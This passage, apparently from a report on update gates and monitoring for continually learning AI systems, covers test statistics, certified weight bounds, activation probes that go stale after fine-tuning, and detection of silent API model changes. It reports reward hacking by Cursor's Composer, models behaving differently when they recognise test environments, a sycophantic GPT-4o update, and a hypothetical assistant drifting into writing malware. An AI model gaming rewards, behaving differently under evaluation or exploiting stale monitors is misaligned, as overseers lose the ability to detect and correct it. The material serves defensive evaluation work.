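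Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but harder for a model to get away with, because real users want their work done and object when it isn't. They add that a reward that captures what users want will, by definition, lead to a better model. The argument works reasonably well for needless questions, which annoy users. It fails for CodeBot, whose dishonest customers are happy with the malware they get. Users' objections also give little protection against insecure code when users don't notice the flaw.

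Cursor continued to find exploits in later models. The Indian Express's *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor and warned that the model was more prone to reward hacking. Cursor found these problems with monitoring agents.

### What Cursor tests before a release

Jackson and colleagues name only one test, CursorBench. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a collection of tasks from the company's own engineering sessions. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks, and the instructions are shorter and vaguer. Cursor also tests how Composer interprets ambiguous requests, follows instructions and handles interruptions, and whether it refrains from editing when the user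 only asked a question. Another test measures the quality of its code.

These tests measure usefulness. Neither the post nor the main text of the technical report describes a test of how Composer handles harmful requests or whether it has dangerous abilities. Cursor may run such tests without publishing them, but the published tests give outsiders no evidence that Composer still refuses harmful requests after an update.

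Even the usefulness tests can miss an exploit. A model that rarely edits would do well on the test of unnecessary editing, so that test alone might have scored the clarifying-question exploit as an improvement. A gate also needs a test of cases where the model should edit.

Cursor runs each evaluation in a fixed version of its production software, so the model has the same tools and instructions it will have in the product. A change in score is then much more likely to come from the weights than from the surrounding software. This practice would suit any check made before an update is released.

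### The steps of an update gate

The developer first runs a fixed regression set, which uses the same prompts for every update so that the developer can compare answers one by one and inspect every difference. The set should include prompts that exposed failures since corrected, as well as refusals and ordinary tasks that the system must keep getting right. Running only the prompts whose answers are most likely to have changed would save money, but Sheng and Lu found no signal that reliably identifies them across tasks.

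The developer then tests the update on fresh prompts, which nobody has used for training or for an earlier gate. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on both a persistent set and a fresh one that reflects changes in what users ask. Fresh prompts may be harder or easier than last month's, so the developer must also run the release baseline on them, which requires keeping the old weights and software that can run them.

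The third part is safety and ability tests, which for CodeBot would be the same malware and exploitation tests as in the sandbox. Abbas and colleagues suggest comparing how often two versions answer, decline, pass the request to a person or authorise an action. They warn that this comparison misses changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same. For example, both versions of CodeBot might answer a request, one with safe code and the other with code that leaks passwords. Abbas and colleagues also want limits on serious failures to hold for each affected group of users, because an average can hide a much higher failure rate in one group.

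An update that passes then goes to a small share of users, a step engineers call a canary release. It can reveal what tests in an artificial environment miss. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes tell when an environment is fake and then behaves differently. A canary release also provides large samples quickly. One per cent of Tab's traffic for an hour is about 167,000 requests, enough to detect even a small fall in acceptance.

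The canary is much weaker at detecting rare harms. If one request in 10,000 asked for malware, those 167,000 requests would include only about 17 malware requests. The developer therefore can't drop the malware tests just because the canary shows no problems.

Finally, the developer uses a decision rule to release or reject the update based on the results. The developer should write this rule before seeing any results, because otherwise it is easy to explain away a bad score on an update that everybody wants to ship.

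There is little published evidence on how well gates work. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) follows one application through four weeks and more than 20 internal releases. The gate stopped a build that cited its sources inadequately, and none of the builds it passed was later rolled back. But if 20 builds had passed without a rollback, the true rollback rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). A build that is never rolled back can also have a fault that nobody noticed. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update had passed the company's checks.

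### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose that 1% of CodeBot's answers to a broad collection of risky requests are unsafe at release, and its developers want to detect a rise to 2%. They choose a one-sided 5% test, which raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. They also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of an alarm if the rate really has doubled. With separate random samples, the number of prompts for each version is roughly:

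n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution for a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. The answer is about 1,830 prompts per version. Detecting a smaller rise, from 1% to 1.5%, takes about 6,100.

An unreliable grader pushes these numbers up. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that judges built on Claude or Gemini typically change their verdict 5% of the time when they grade the same item again. Suppose CodeBot's judge mislabels a random 2% of safe answers and 2% of unsafe ones. True unsafe-answer rates of 1% and 2% would then appear as 2.96% and 3.92%, and the developers would need about 4,460 prompts per version to tell them apart. If they replace the judge between updates, they must also regrade the old answers, or a change in grading could look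 like a change in CodeBot.

### Deciding what counts as a pass

A test for harm often finds none simply because it is too small. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) compares three rules that developers might use. Let D be the new version's true score minus the old one's, D̂ the measured difference, σ its standard error (the typical size of its random error), and ε the largest drop in score the developers will tolerate.

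The point-estimate rule releases an update if D̂ is at least −ε. The no-detected-harm rule releases it unless the evidence shows a loss greater than ε. The non-inferiority rule releases it only if the evidence shows that any loss is smaller than ε. In the paper's example, the tolerance ε is 0.05, the standard error is 0.10, and the update has a true loss of 0.20. The paper gives this update's chance of passing under the no-detected-harm and non-inferiority rules. The other figures in the table follow from the same assumptions.

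| Rule | Passes if | Harmful update passes | Unchanged system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | D̂ ≥ −ε | 6.7% | 69% |
| No detected harm | D̂ + 1.645σ ≥ −ε | 55.8% | 98% |
| Non-inferiority | D̂ − 1.645σ ≥ −ε | 0.083% | 13% |

The no-detected-harm rule would release an update whose harm is four times the limit more than half the time. The non-inferiority rule would almost never release such an update, but with so little data it would also reject 87% of updates that changed nothing. Reducing the standard error to 0.02, which takes about 25 times as many prompts, would let about 80% of these harmless updates through. Non-inferiority is the better rule for safety properties because developers who want to ship an update must then collect enough evidence for it.

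With CodeBot's failure rate of 1% and a tolerance of half a percentage point, the test would require about 4,900 prompts for each of the baseline and the updated version to give an unchanged version an 80% chance of passing. Sending the same prompts to both versions can reduce this number. If their outcomes differ on 1% of prompts, half for better and half for worse, about 2,500 shared prompts are enough.

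Most gates contain several tests, and an update should have to pass all of them. If each test has at most a 5% chance of passing an update that breaks that test's limit, the whole gate also has at most a 5% chance of releasing that update. But requiring an update to pass every test also blocks more harmless updates. If four independent tests each pass a harmless update 80% of the time, it will pass all four only 41% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 1.7 times as many prompts in each test.

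### Small losses that add up

Even a small tolerance for each update can allow a large total increase in failures. If CodeBot updates daily and each version may fail half a percentage point more often than the last, its failure rate could rise from 1% to 16% in 30 days without any update exceeding the limit. If the developers instead compare each version with the release baseline, the total increase is limited to half a point, however many updates there are.

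Comparing consecutive versions can also miss steady drift. Suppose CodeBot's failure rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a day. With 1,830 prompts per version, a test against the previous day's version has about a 9% chance of raising an alarm, not much higher than its 5% false-alarm rate. By day 30, the failure rate is 4%, and a comparison with the release baseline would almost certainly detect the increase.

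Composer's falling editing rate may have been a similar case. Cursor checks each update for significant regressions against the previous version, so a gradual decline could pass many times.

The previous version is still a useful comparison for ordinary quality. If CodeBot has become better at programming since release, an update could undo all of that improvement and still match the release baseline. The developers can use the release baseline for safety limits, and both the release version and the previous version for quality. If they deliberately change what counts as safe behaviour, they should approve a new baseline openly, after a full release test, and keep the old one for reference.

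### Correcting for repeated tests

If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 independent tests of an unchanged system is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Developers who test daily would see a false alarm most months, and may start to ignore alarms.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 30 tests, each may have a false-alarm rate of only 0.17%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% even when the tests are not independent. To detect a rise from 1% to 2% with the same 80% power, the developers need about 4,200 prompts per version instead of 1,830.

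When a system keeps updating, the total number of tests is unknown, so developers can't divide a fixed error budget equally among them. They can instead give each test a smaller share than the last, for example by allowing test number t an error rate of 0.05/[t(t + 1)]. These rates never add up to more than 5%, but by the 30th test the permitted rate is about 0.005%, so detecting the same rise takes far more data. Developers can also start a new budget each month and accept that errors will accumulate over the year.

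Correcting for false alarms can make a gate less safe. *Certifying Model Upgrades* points out that the no-detected-harm rule becomes easier to pass when it requires stronger evidence of harm. With a correction for 30 tests, the harmful update in the table would pass about 92% of the time, up from 56%. Under non-inferiority, the correction makes the gate stricter, because passing then requires stronger evidence that the update is harmless. For CodeBot's half-point limit, the sample needed would grow from about 4,900 prompts per version to about 11,300.

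As a compromise, developers often repeat any test that raises an alarm, using fresh prompts. If they act only when both tests raise an alarm, the chance of acting on a false alarm over 30 updates drops from 79% to about 7%. But they would then miss a real doubling of the failure rate 36% of the time, because each test has only an 80% chance of detecting it. It is safer to hold the update back while the second test runs and to make that test larger.

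Canary releases raise the same issue within a single update. An engineer who watches the results and stops as soon as they look bad runs a new test at every look. Five equally spaced looks, each at the usual two-sided 5% level, raise the false-alarm rate to about 14%. Sequential tests set stricter limits for the early looks, so the engineer can stop a clearly bad release early without exceeding the intended overall false-alarm rate.

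### Cost and worn-out tests

If CodeBot updated every five hours, a gate with 4,900 prompts would require about 706,000 answers a month, not counting the baseline. At two cents an answer, that would cost about $14,000 a month, which a company with one widely used model could easily pay. Long programming tasks or human graders would cost much more, and a gate for every personal version would multiply the cost by the number of users.

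Time may be a harder limit. Jackson and colleagues want fresh data because training on an older version's behaviour is harder and makes the model more likely to over-optimise its reward. If the gate took two days, their five-hour cycle would be training on outdated responses. To avoid this, a developer could run the fast cycle with a small group of consenting users and release a version to everyone else once a week, after a full gate. One per cent of Tab's traffic would still provide four million requests a day, but those users would receive less thoroughly tested versions.

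Abbas and colleagues suggest another way to reduce the number of gates. A developer can first put new information in stored memory, watch how the system uses it, and change the weights only for patterns that prove stable. The memory then needs its own controls, including rules on what the system may write and how long entries last. CodeBot could hold back its new notes and admit them in batches, with each batch going through the gate.

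Tests also lose value with use, because developers may tune training to the regression set, as they may to sandbox tests. Leaks can also make tests less useful. Cursor notes that public benchmarks often end up in training data, and that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, after finding that leading models could reproduce the answers from memory. Cursor draws CursorBench from private sessions and regularly replaces its tasks with harder ones. This keeps the benchmark relevant, but scores from different editions aren't directly comparable unless the company reruns the old versions.

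Even with fresh prompts for every test, a harmful update can pass the gate if developers submit it enough times. Suppose an update is exactly at the limit of what the developers consider harmful, so it has a 5% chance of passing. If they resubmit it unchanged with new prompts each time, it is more likely than not to pass within 14 attempts. The gate should therefore record every attempt, including the failures, and count them all in the error budget. Occasionally running a sealed test set, as in the sandbox, would show whether the everyday tests are still reliable.

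### Proving that an update stays within bounds

A mathematical guarantee could replace much of this testing. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes how to calculate in advance a region of weights where a model keeps a required score on an old task. Any update inside the region is acceptable, whatever data or training method produced it. If an update falls outside, software moves it to a nearby point inside before anyone uses the model.

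In its simplest form, the region is a box that sets a lower and an upper limit for each weight. Interval bound propagation passes these limits through the network layer by layer to calculate the worst output that any combination of weights in the box could produce. An optimisation procedure then enlarges the box as far as it can while the worst case still meets the required score. For a series of tasks, updates must stay where all the tasks' boxes overlap.

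The two-weight models from the discussion of release tests show how this works. Both models return 1 for an input of 1, and outputs above 1.2 are forbidden. Model A has weights of 1 and 1, and each can change by up to about 0.095 without pushing the output past the limit, because 1.095² is just under 1.2. Model B has weights of 10 and 0.1. If the same limit on change applies to both of its weights, each can change by only about 0.0197, roughly a fifth as much. The harmless training step that raised model B's smaller weight to 0.15, and its output to 1.5, would now stop at about 0.1197, leaving the output just below 1.2. Because the method examines the weights, it can protect a fragile model even when nobody could distinguish it from a robust one by questioning it.

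The guarantee holds only if the examples used to certify the box are independent random draws from the old task and the score has known upper and lower limits. Because the sample is finite, the guarantee also has a chosen probability of being wrong. It covers the average score on that task, so individual answers may still get worse, and it doesn't protect behaviours that the score leaves out. The basic method also requires monotonic activation functions, whose output never falls when the input rises. Many current language models use functions that don't meet this condition, but Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say it can be relaxed.

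Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested small models. To recognise handwritten digits, they trained a network with two convolutional layers of eight channels each and one further layer. For photographs, they used ResNet18, an image model with about 11 million weights, but updated only a classifier at the end of it. For language, they trained a single linear layer to detect hate speech or classify sentiment, using numerical representations of text from larger, frozen models. They describe these results as the first empirical evidence that such guarantees can work in real language-model systems. That is fair for a classifier attached to a language model, but they did not update a model that writes answers.

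The digit experiment took little computing time, 43 seconds compared with 16 for ordinary training. The more serious drawback was that the model learned less. In one difficult version of the task, a model confined to its box reached only 20% accuracy on new digits. Accuracy rose to 73% when the experimenters used a small sample of the future task to decide which weights should have room to change, but a developer often won't know what the system will have to learn next.

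Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that the calculated limits become looser as networks get deeper and wider. In a deep network, the early layers may barely be able to change, so most of the learning has to happen in the last few layers. For a model the size of Composer 2, which has about a trillion weights, a box small enough to certify might leave almost no room for useful updates.

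## Monitoring drift across many personal versions

An update gate suits a shared model because each update produces one new version to test. If every customer's copy learns privately, there are as many versions as customers. Suppose a million people each have their own CodeBot, with its own notes or small set of weights. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% takes about 1,830 prompts per version. At two cents an answer, that costs about $37 for one shared model. Testing all million copies once takes 1.83 billion runs and costs about $37 million, and the results start to become outdated as soon as customers use their copies again.

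### What a random sample can show

A developer can test a random sample of instances instead. An instance counts as bad if its failure rate has at least doubled since release. If the developer tests 300 instances and finds none bad, then by the rule of three the 95% upper bound on the share of bad instances is about 1%, or 10,000 of the million. The bound depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the number of customers. Testing 2,995 instances and finding none bad would lower the bound to 0.1%, or 1,000 customers, and would take about 5.5 million runs. But to be 95% sure that fewer than ten of the million are bad, the developer would have to test about 259,000 of them and find none bad.

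These limits assume that the test always classifies an instance correctly, but the 1,830-prompt test wrongly flags 5% of unchanged instances, or about 15 in a sample of 300. If the developer retests the flagged instances and counts as bad only those flagged again, the procedure catches just 64% of instances whose failure rate has doubled. Even if it finds no bad instances in a sample of 300, up to about 1.6% of all instances, or nearly 16,000, could be bad.

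The developer could also use the same 549,000 runs to send ten prompts to each of 54,900 instances. Answers from the same instance tend to resemble each other. If their correlation is 0.1, this design is equivalent to about 289,000 independent prompts, compared with only about 3,000 for the original design. It therefore measures the average failure rate far more precisely, but it is poor at finding individual bad instances. Following up every instance that fails at least two of its ten prompts would catch 62% of instances that fail one request in five, but only 9% of those that fail one in twenty.

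Measuring how fast real customers' assistants drift would help developers choose these numbers. Zhao, Mao, Shao and their colleagues didn't measure this, because they ran the agents themselves on prepared tasks. Al-Tawaha and colleagues came closer by replaying real Enron mailboxes, but nobody was using those assistants for work.

### Choosing which instances to test

Developers can improve their odds of catching the problems they expect by sampling the riskiest instances more heavily, but this weakens their evidence about the rest. Suppose 50,000 of a million instances look risky because they have long memories, powerful tools or users who often object to refusals, and that 1,000 of these have gone bad while all the other instances are fine. A random sample of 300 from the whole million has a 26% chance of including a bad one, whereas a sample of 200 from the risky group has a 98% chance.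 But if the developer spends the remaining 100 tests on the other 950,000 instances and finds nothing, about 28,000 of those could still be bad.

Testers can also reduce their work by grouping similar instances and testing a few from each group. This works well when the members have learned the same thing from the same source. If 40,000 customers have installed one skill file, testing that file covers a risk they all share. Grouping works badly when a single unusual event changes an instance's behavior, as one refund did for Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent. If 1% of a group's members behave badly, testing three members has only about a 3% chance of finding one that does.

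Reusing the same probe prompts on every instance also saves work. The developer has to collect the release baseline's answers only once, and software can skip grading any answer identical to one already graded. But a fixed set has the same gaps on every instance. For example, a probe about bank transfers won't retrieve a harmful note about patient records. As in the sandbox, the probes should go to a read-only copy of each instance.

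### Signals from ordinary use

Records of everyday use cover every instance that reports to the developer, including those nobody has tested. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest tracking broad indicators of deployed systems, much as drug regulators collect reports of side effects after approving a medicine. The table lists four possible signals.

| Signal | What a change may mean | What it can miss |
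|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | The system has become more or less willing to help with risky requests | A change in what users ask can hide or imitate a change in the system |
| Tool actions, such as sending files to a new address | The system has picked up a new procedure | Harmful text, and slow changes that come to look normal |
| Complaints | Users have noticed worse answers | Harm that pleases the user, such as malware for a criminal |
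| Number and type of new notes in stored memory | The system is learning faster, or giving itself more instructions | Ordinary-looking notes that cause harm, and any change to the weights |

Each instance provides very little data. Suppose CodeBot normally refuses 95% of risky requests and one instance now refuses only 60%. An alarm that goes off when an instance fulfils at least two of seven such requests would detect this drop 84% of the time. A customer who makes two risky requests a month takes three and a half months to reach seven. The alarm would also go off for 4.4% of unchanged instances, which means 44,000 false alarms among a million unchanged instances.

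A stricter alarm still produces mostly false reports, because bad instances are rare. With a daily false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a million instances produce about 1,000 false alarms a day. If 100 instances were bad and the alarm caught 80 of them, only about 7% of the alarms would be correct. The alarms can help the developer decide which instances to test next, but are too unreliable to justify resetting a customer's assistant.

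### A changed system or changed users

A refusal rate can change without any change in the system, because users ask for different things. In this invented example, CodeBot refuses a constant 0.5% of ordinary requests.

| | Risky share of requests | Risky requests refused | Overall refusal rate | Overall rate with January's requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2% | 95% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| June, same system | 1% | 95% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
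| June, weaker system | 4% | 60% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The overall rate makes it look as if the unchanged system has become laxer and the weakened one stricter. The last column corrects for this by calculating the rate separately for each kind of request and weighting the results by January's mix of requests. The correction depends on sorting requests accurately, and it can't account for changes within a category, such as users learning to phrase risky requests more persuasively.

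Asking the same questions repeatedly keeps differences in what users ask from affecting the comparison. *ChatLog* (2023) did this with ChatGPT, sending it questions from 21 benchmarks at daily and monthly intervals. A developer can also send a small sample of real requests to both the current instance and the release baseline. Both receive the same words, so any systematic difference in their answers comes from the system. Many differences will be harmless, though, because the baseline lacks information about the customer's preferences and projects. A grader must therefore judge whether the instance's answer is less safe than the baseline's.

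### Private memories and customers' own machines

Several of these methods require access to private material. A personal memory may hold medical details, passwords or a company's source code, and the developer may have promised not to read it. Testing only customers who volunteer would avoid this problem but bias the sample, because people who use CodeBot to write malware are unlikely to volunteer. Human-readable memory, which Pacchiardi and colleagues list among their complementary defences, lets customers check their own notes even if the developer may not read them.

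Software can also run the probes where the memory is stored and send back only the result. Even a result such as "this instance writes malware" can reveal something about the instance's owner. Randomised response, a method survey researchers use to protect people who answer sensitive questions, would work here too. Each instance tests itself and tosses a virtual coin. On heads it reports its true result, and on tails it reports "bad" or "fine" at random.

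If 1% of instances are bad, 25.5% of the reports will be "bad". The developer subtracts the 25% expected from chance and doubles the remainder to recover the 1%. With a million reports, the margin of error is about 0.17 percentage points. About 97% of the "bad" reports come from healthy instances, so the developer can't learn much about an owner from a single report or tell which instances to repair. The developer also couldn't detect 100 bad instances in a million, because that number is well within the margin of error.

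When CodeBot runs on a customer's own computer, the developer may receive no data. The developer could ship the probes and a grader with the product and make learning stop whenever a self-test fails or is overdue. This would protect honest customers from drift they haven't noticed, but it would do little against someone who wants malware, because whoever controls the machine can read the probes, alter the software or fake the report.

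### Monitors go stale too

Developers usually set up monitors using the version of a model they release. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a monitor that reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers. As the model learns, the monitor may raise alarms about requests the model now handles well, or miss new kinds of failure.

The problem is especially clear for activation monitors, which read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a request. The simplest is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a fixed number learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. Geometrically, the total measures how far the activations point in one direction. If an update changes the direction that represents, say, a harmful request, the old probe measures the wrong direction.

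Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained four kinds of linear probe on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first kind was trained to detect harmful requests, the second to detect personal information, the third to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them, and the fourth to detect high-stakes situations in artificial examples. Duan trained each kind at six depths in the network, with five different samples of training data, then froze the probes and ran them on updated versions of the models.

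Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs fewer resources to run. Three were LoRA adapters, trained for general instructions, refusals or the removal of personal information. Three more merged those adapters into the main weights. The twelfth was QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a quantised model. Because three quantised versions existed only for Qwen, there were 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, depth and training sample.

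Duan measured each probe by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Before the full run, Duan defined a large drop as a fall of at least 0.05 and an unusable probe as one with an AUC below 0.70.

| Update | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard quantisation (INT8, NF4) | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
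| Weight-only quantisation (GPTQ, AWQ) | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations (W8A8) | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Quantisation, which aims to keep a model's answers the same, mostly left the probes working, but fine-tuning often made them stale. The results also varied with what the probe was meant to detect. Across all updates, large drops occurred in 57.1% of combinations for personal information, 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high stakes and 7.9% for unsafe requests with safe lookalikes. Quantisation accounts for at most 16 of the 360 large drops in the personal-information probes, so at least 82% of those probes had a large drop after fine-tuning.

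Average scores understate the practical loss because a deployed monitor must keep false alarms rare. The high-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014 in AUC, but at a threshold that flags 1% of negative examples, the share of real cases they caught fell by a median of 11.7 percentage points.

The 2,520 combinations provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests would. The fine-tuning results come mainly from four adapters for each of two models, and nearly the same probes failed with the ordinary and merged versions. Duan calculates confidence intervals as if the combinations were independent, so the intervals are probably too narrow. The gap between quantisation and fine-tuning is large enough to remain credible despite this, and three separately trained safety adapters gave similar results. The claim that QLoRA is especially damaging is weaker because it is based on comparing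 one safety adapter per model with an average over three different training purposes.

### Repairing a stale probe

When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost performance in 42 combinations. The information was mostly still there but had moved. As a simplified example of how much a change of direction can matter, suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.95 and the random variation is equal in every direction. If an update rotates the relevant direction by 60 degrees, half of the separation along the old direction remains, and the AUC falls to about 0.79.

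Duan's least demanding repair corrects for such movement without labelled examples. The developer sends the same prompts to the old and new models and records the activations from each. Software then finds a mathematical map that turns the new activations into something close to the old ones, and the developer runs the frozen probe on the result. Of the 216 combinations Duan tested, 105 needed no repair, and the map repaired the other 111 without new labels or retraining.

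Recovering half of the lost AUC was enough to count as success, a fairly low standard, and the repaired probes did much better. For personal information, they reached a typical AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to deliberately mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, which is good evidence that the maps fitted to correctly matched pairs reflect a real correspondence.

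Fitting the map requires the old model, which is another reason to keep the release baseline. Fitting doesn't require labels, but checking that the repair worked does. If a million instances had separate weights, each would need its own map, and would need new maps as it kept learning. Duan repaired probes after single updates and did not test whether the method still works after a hundred updates.

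Duan also trained a predictor to identify which probes would fail, using only information available before anyone tested them on the updated model. Rechecking the 30% of probes it ranked highest caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives did. It predicted well for types of update it had not seen, but for an unseen language model it barely beat a simple table of past averages. Duan recommends using it to decide which probes to check first, but says it can't replace the check.

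### Probes that work on more than one model

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) propose a probe that depends less on any one model's internal layout. They choose a few hundred example texts, called anchors, and run each model on them. For a new request, they calculate the angle between the model's activations and those for each anchor. These angles are the probe's only input, so with 300 anchors the input is 300 numbers, however large the model is. Their main version combines activations from all the model's layers.

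The most relevant result for personal versions of one model comes from Bakker and Louizos, who froze probes for unsafe requests and then fine-tuned two Qwen models to refuse more. On average, standard probes lost 0.048 to 0.098 in AUC, while anchored probes lost 0.001 to 0.042. A version that used anchors at only one layer did worse than standard probes on the larger model, losing up to 0.130, so the benefit depends on combining layers.

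Bakker and Louizos saw substantial drops in the standard probes even though they used the same collection of safe and unsafe requests on which Duan's probes had been the most stable. Duan's finding that QLoRA was worse than LoRA didn't hold consistently either. Which probes go stale therefore seems to depend on the details of the training, so a developer should recheck every type of probe.

Moving a probe to a different model worked less reliably. On BeaverTails, a set of prompts for testing safety, probes scored 0.949 on the model they were trained on and 0.864 on other models in the main group. They scored 0.630 and 0.575 on two newer models from outside that group, but these estimates are uncertain because few of those models' answers were unsafe. In another test, transferred probes that predict whether a mathematical answer will be correct scored 0.524 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, barely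 better than guessing. Probes trained on that model scored about 0.785, so it did contain information that the transferred probes missed.

Bakker and Louizos suggest that an organisation could run a transferred probe on its own model and private data without sharing either. That would suit customers who keep CodeBot on their own machines. But someone would still have to check the probe against labelled examples from the customer's system, because the transfer can fail without any visible sign.

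### Detecting a silent change from outside

Outsiders usually see only a model's answers. Their software sends requests through an interface called an API, and the provider can replace the model behind it without telling them. An early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared how accurately the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 could tell whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved greatly. Chen and colleagues attribute part of GPT-4's fall to the June version responding less to prompts that asked it to reason step by step.

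A fall in accuracy shows that something changed, but a model can also change while its score stays the same. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) looks for such changes by statistically comparing two sets of answers. If two interfaces serve the same model, answers from different interfaces should resemble each other as closely as answers from the same interface do. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The test distinguished one provider's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini from the official versions on both mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify that a provider serves the right model, since the test covers only the questions asked.

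A dishonest provider could also swap the model for only some requests (*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, 2025). If it swaps 10% of them at random, the difference between its answers and the original model's is a tenth of what a full swap would produce, and detecting it takes roughly 100 times as many samples. Accidental faults can also affect only some requests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that faults at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

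Some APIs return the probabilities a model assigned to its most likely next tokens, which carry much more information than the chosen token alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the letter "x", requested one token and compared the average log probabilities at two different times. These averages vary slightly even when the model is unchanged, because other customers' requests and differences in hardware affect the calculation. The researchers shuffled measurements between the two sets many times to see how often chance alone produced a difference as large as the one they observed.

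Their method costs about $0.14 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing and $332 for a set of algebra questions. Its AUC for recognising altered models was 0.915, compared with 0.670 for model equality testing and 0.878 for the algebra questions. The margins of error for their method and the algebra questions overlap, so its clearest advantage over the questions is its price. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (models offered by particular providers) every hour for more than four months. They found changes at a rate of 2.2 a year per endpoint at Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes.

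Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities, but the 2026 method needs only the answers. It searches for border inputs, prompts where two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses between tokens. If an update puts one tied token's score 0.01 ahead, its chance of beating the other rises from 50% to only 50.25% at a temperature of 1, but to 99.995% at 0.001. At the lowest temperature, a tiny update can turn a mixture of two answers into the same answer every time.

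Chauvin and colleagues sent up to five border inputs to each of 53 endpoints three times a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the difference lasted at least four days, and found eight. Together AI's public log confirmed one of them, showing that the provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model with seven billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. The other seven have no direct confirmation. Most of the endpoints were cheap, so eight out of 53 is not an estimate of how often leading products change.

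These detectors can show that a model has changed, but not whether the change matters. A new graphics chip could trigger them, and so could a loss of refusals. If a model updates every five hours, as Composer did, they would keep reporting that it had changed, which customers already know, and outsiders would need safety tests to learn more. Personal instances are even harder to monitor, because an outsider can't query another customer's assistant. A researcher could open several accounts, give each a scripted history lasting months and send them the same probes at intervals. That would measure how the product drifts under those scripts, but not what real customers have taught their own copies.

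## Finding out what an update changed

A failed test or a monitor's alarm shows that a system behaves differently, but not why. To find the cause, auditors choose two versions to compare, reproduce the difference in behaviour, and work out whether it comes from the memory, the tools or the weights. They then identify the experience that caused the change and remove it from a copy to see whether the old behaviour returns. This mostly takes good records and patience when the change is in stored memory, but it is much harder when the change is in the weights, and outsiders can rarely attempt the whole sequence.

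### From a weakened refusal to a stored note

In this made-up example, a company's CodeBot has fixed weights, several tools and a file of notes that it writes for itself. In a routine check on 17 May, a read-only copy of CodeBot receives 300 malware requests, with an objection after each refusal, and fulfils 24 of them. The same check on 3 May found no failures.

The auditors use the saved copy from 3 May as the old version. For the new version, they immediately copy the current system, because the live CodeBot is still learning.

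They then read the 24 answers, since a faulty grader can create an apparent change, and run both versions again. Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, studied a safety harness, which is a layer of instructions and software around a fixed model. A second model rewrites the harness in response to failures. In one round of tests, most of the GPT-5.3-Codex responses that their judge scored as successful attacks were harmless summaries of a document. The summaries mentioned an instruction planted in the document, and the judge had counted describing the instruction as obeying it.

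If the difference is real, the auditors swap one part at a time between the versions. The weights are identical, so only the tools and notes need testing.

| Configuration | Malware requests fulfilled, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Old version | 0 |
| New version | 24 |
| New version with the old tools | 23 |
| New version with the old notes | 1 |
| Old version with the new notes | 22 |

Restoring the old notes eliminates almost all the failures, and adding the new notes to the old version produces almost as many. The auditors need both tests because some failures require two changes at once. If a new note caused failures only when the model used a new tool, restoring the old notes would stop the failures, but adding the new notes to the old version would not produce them.

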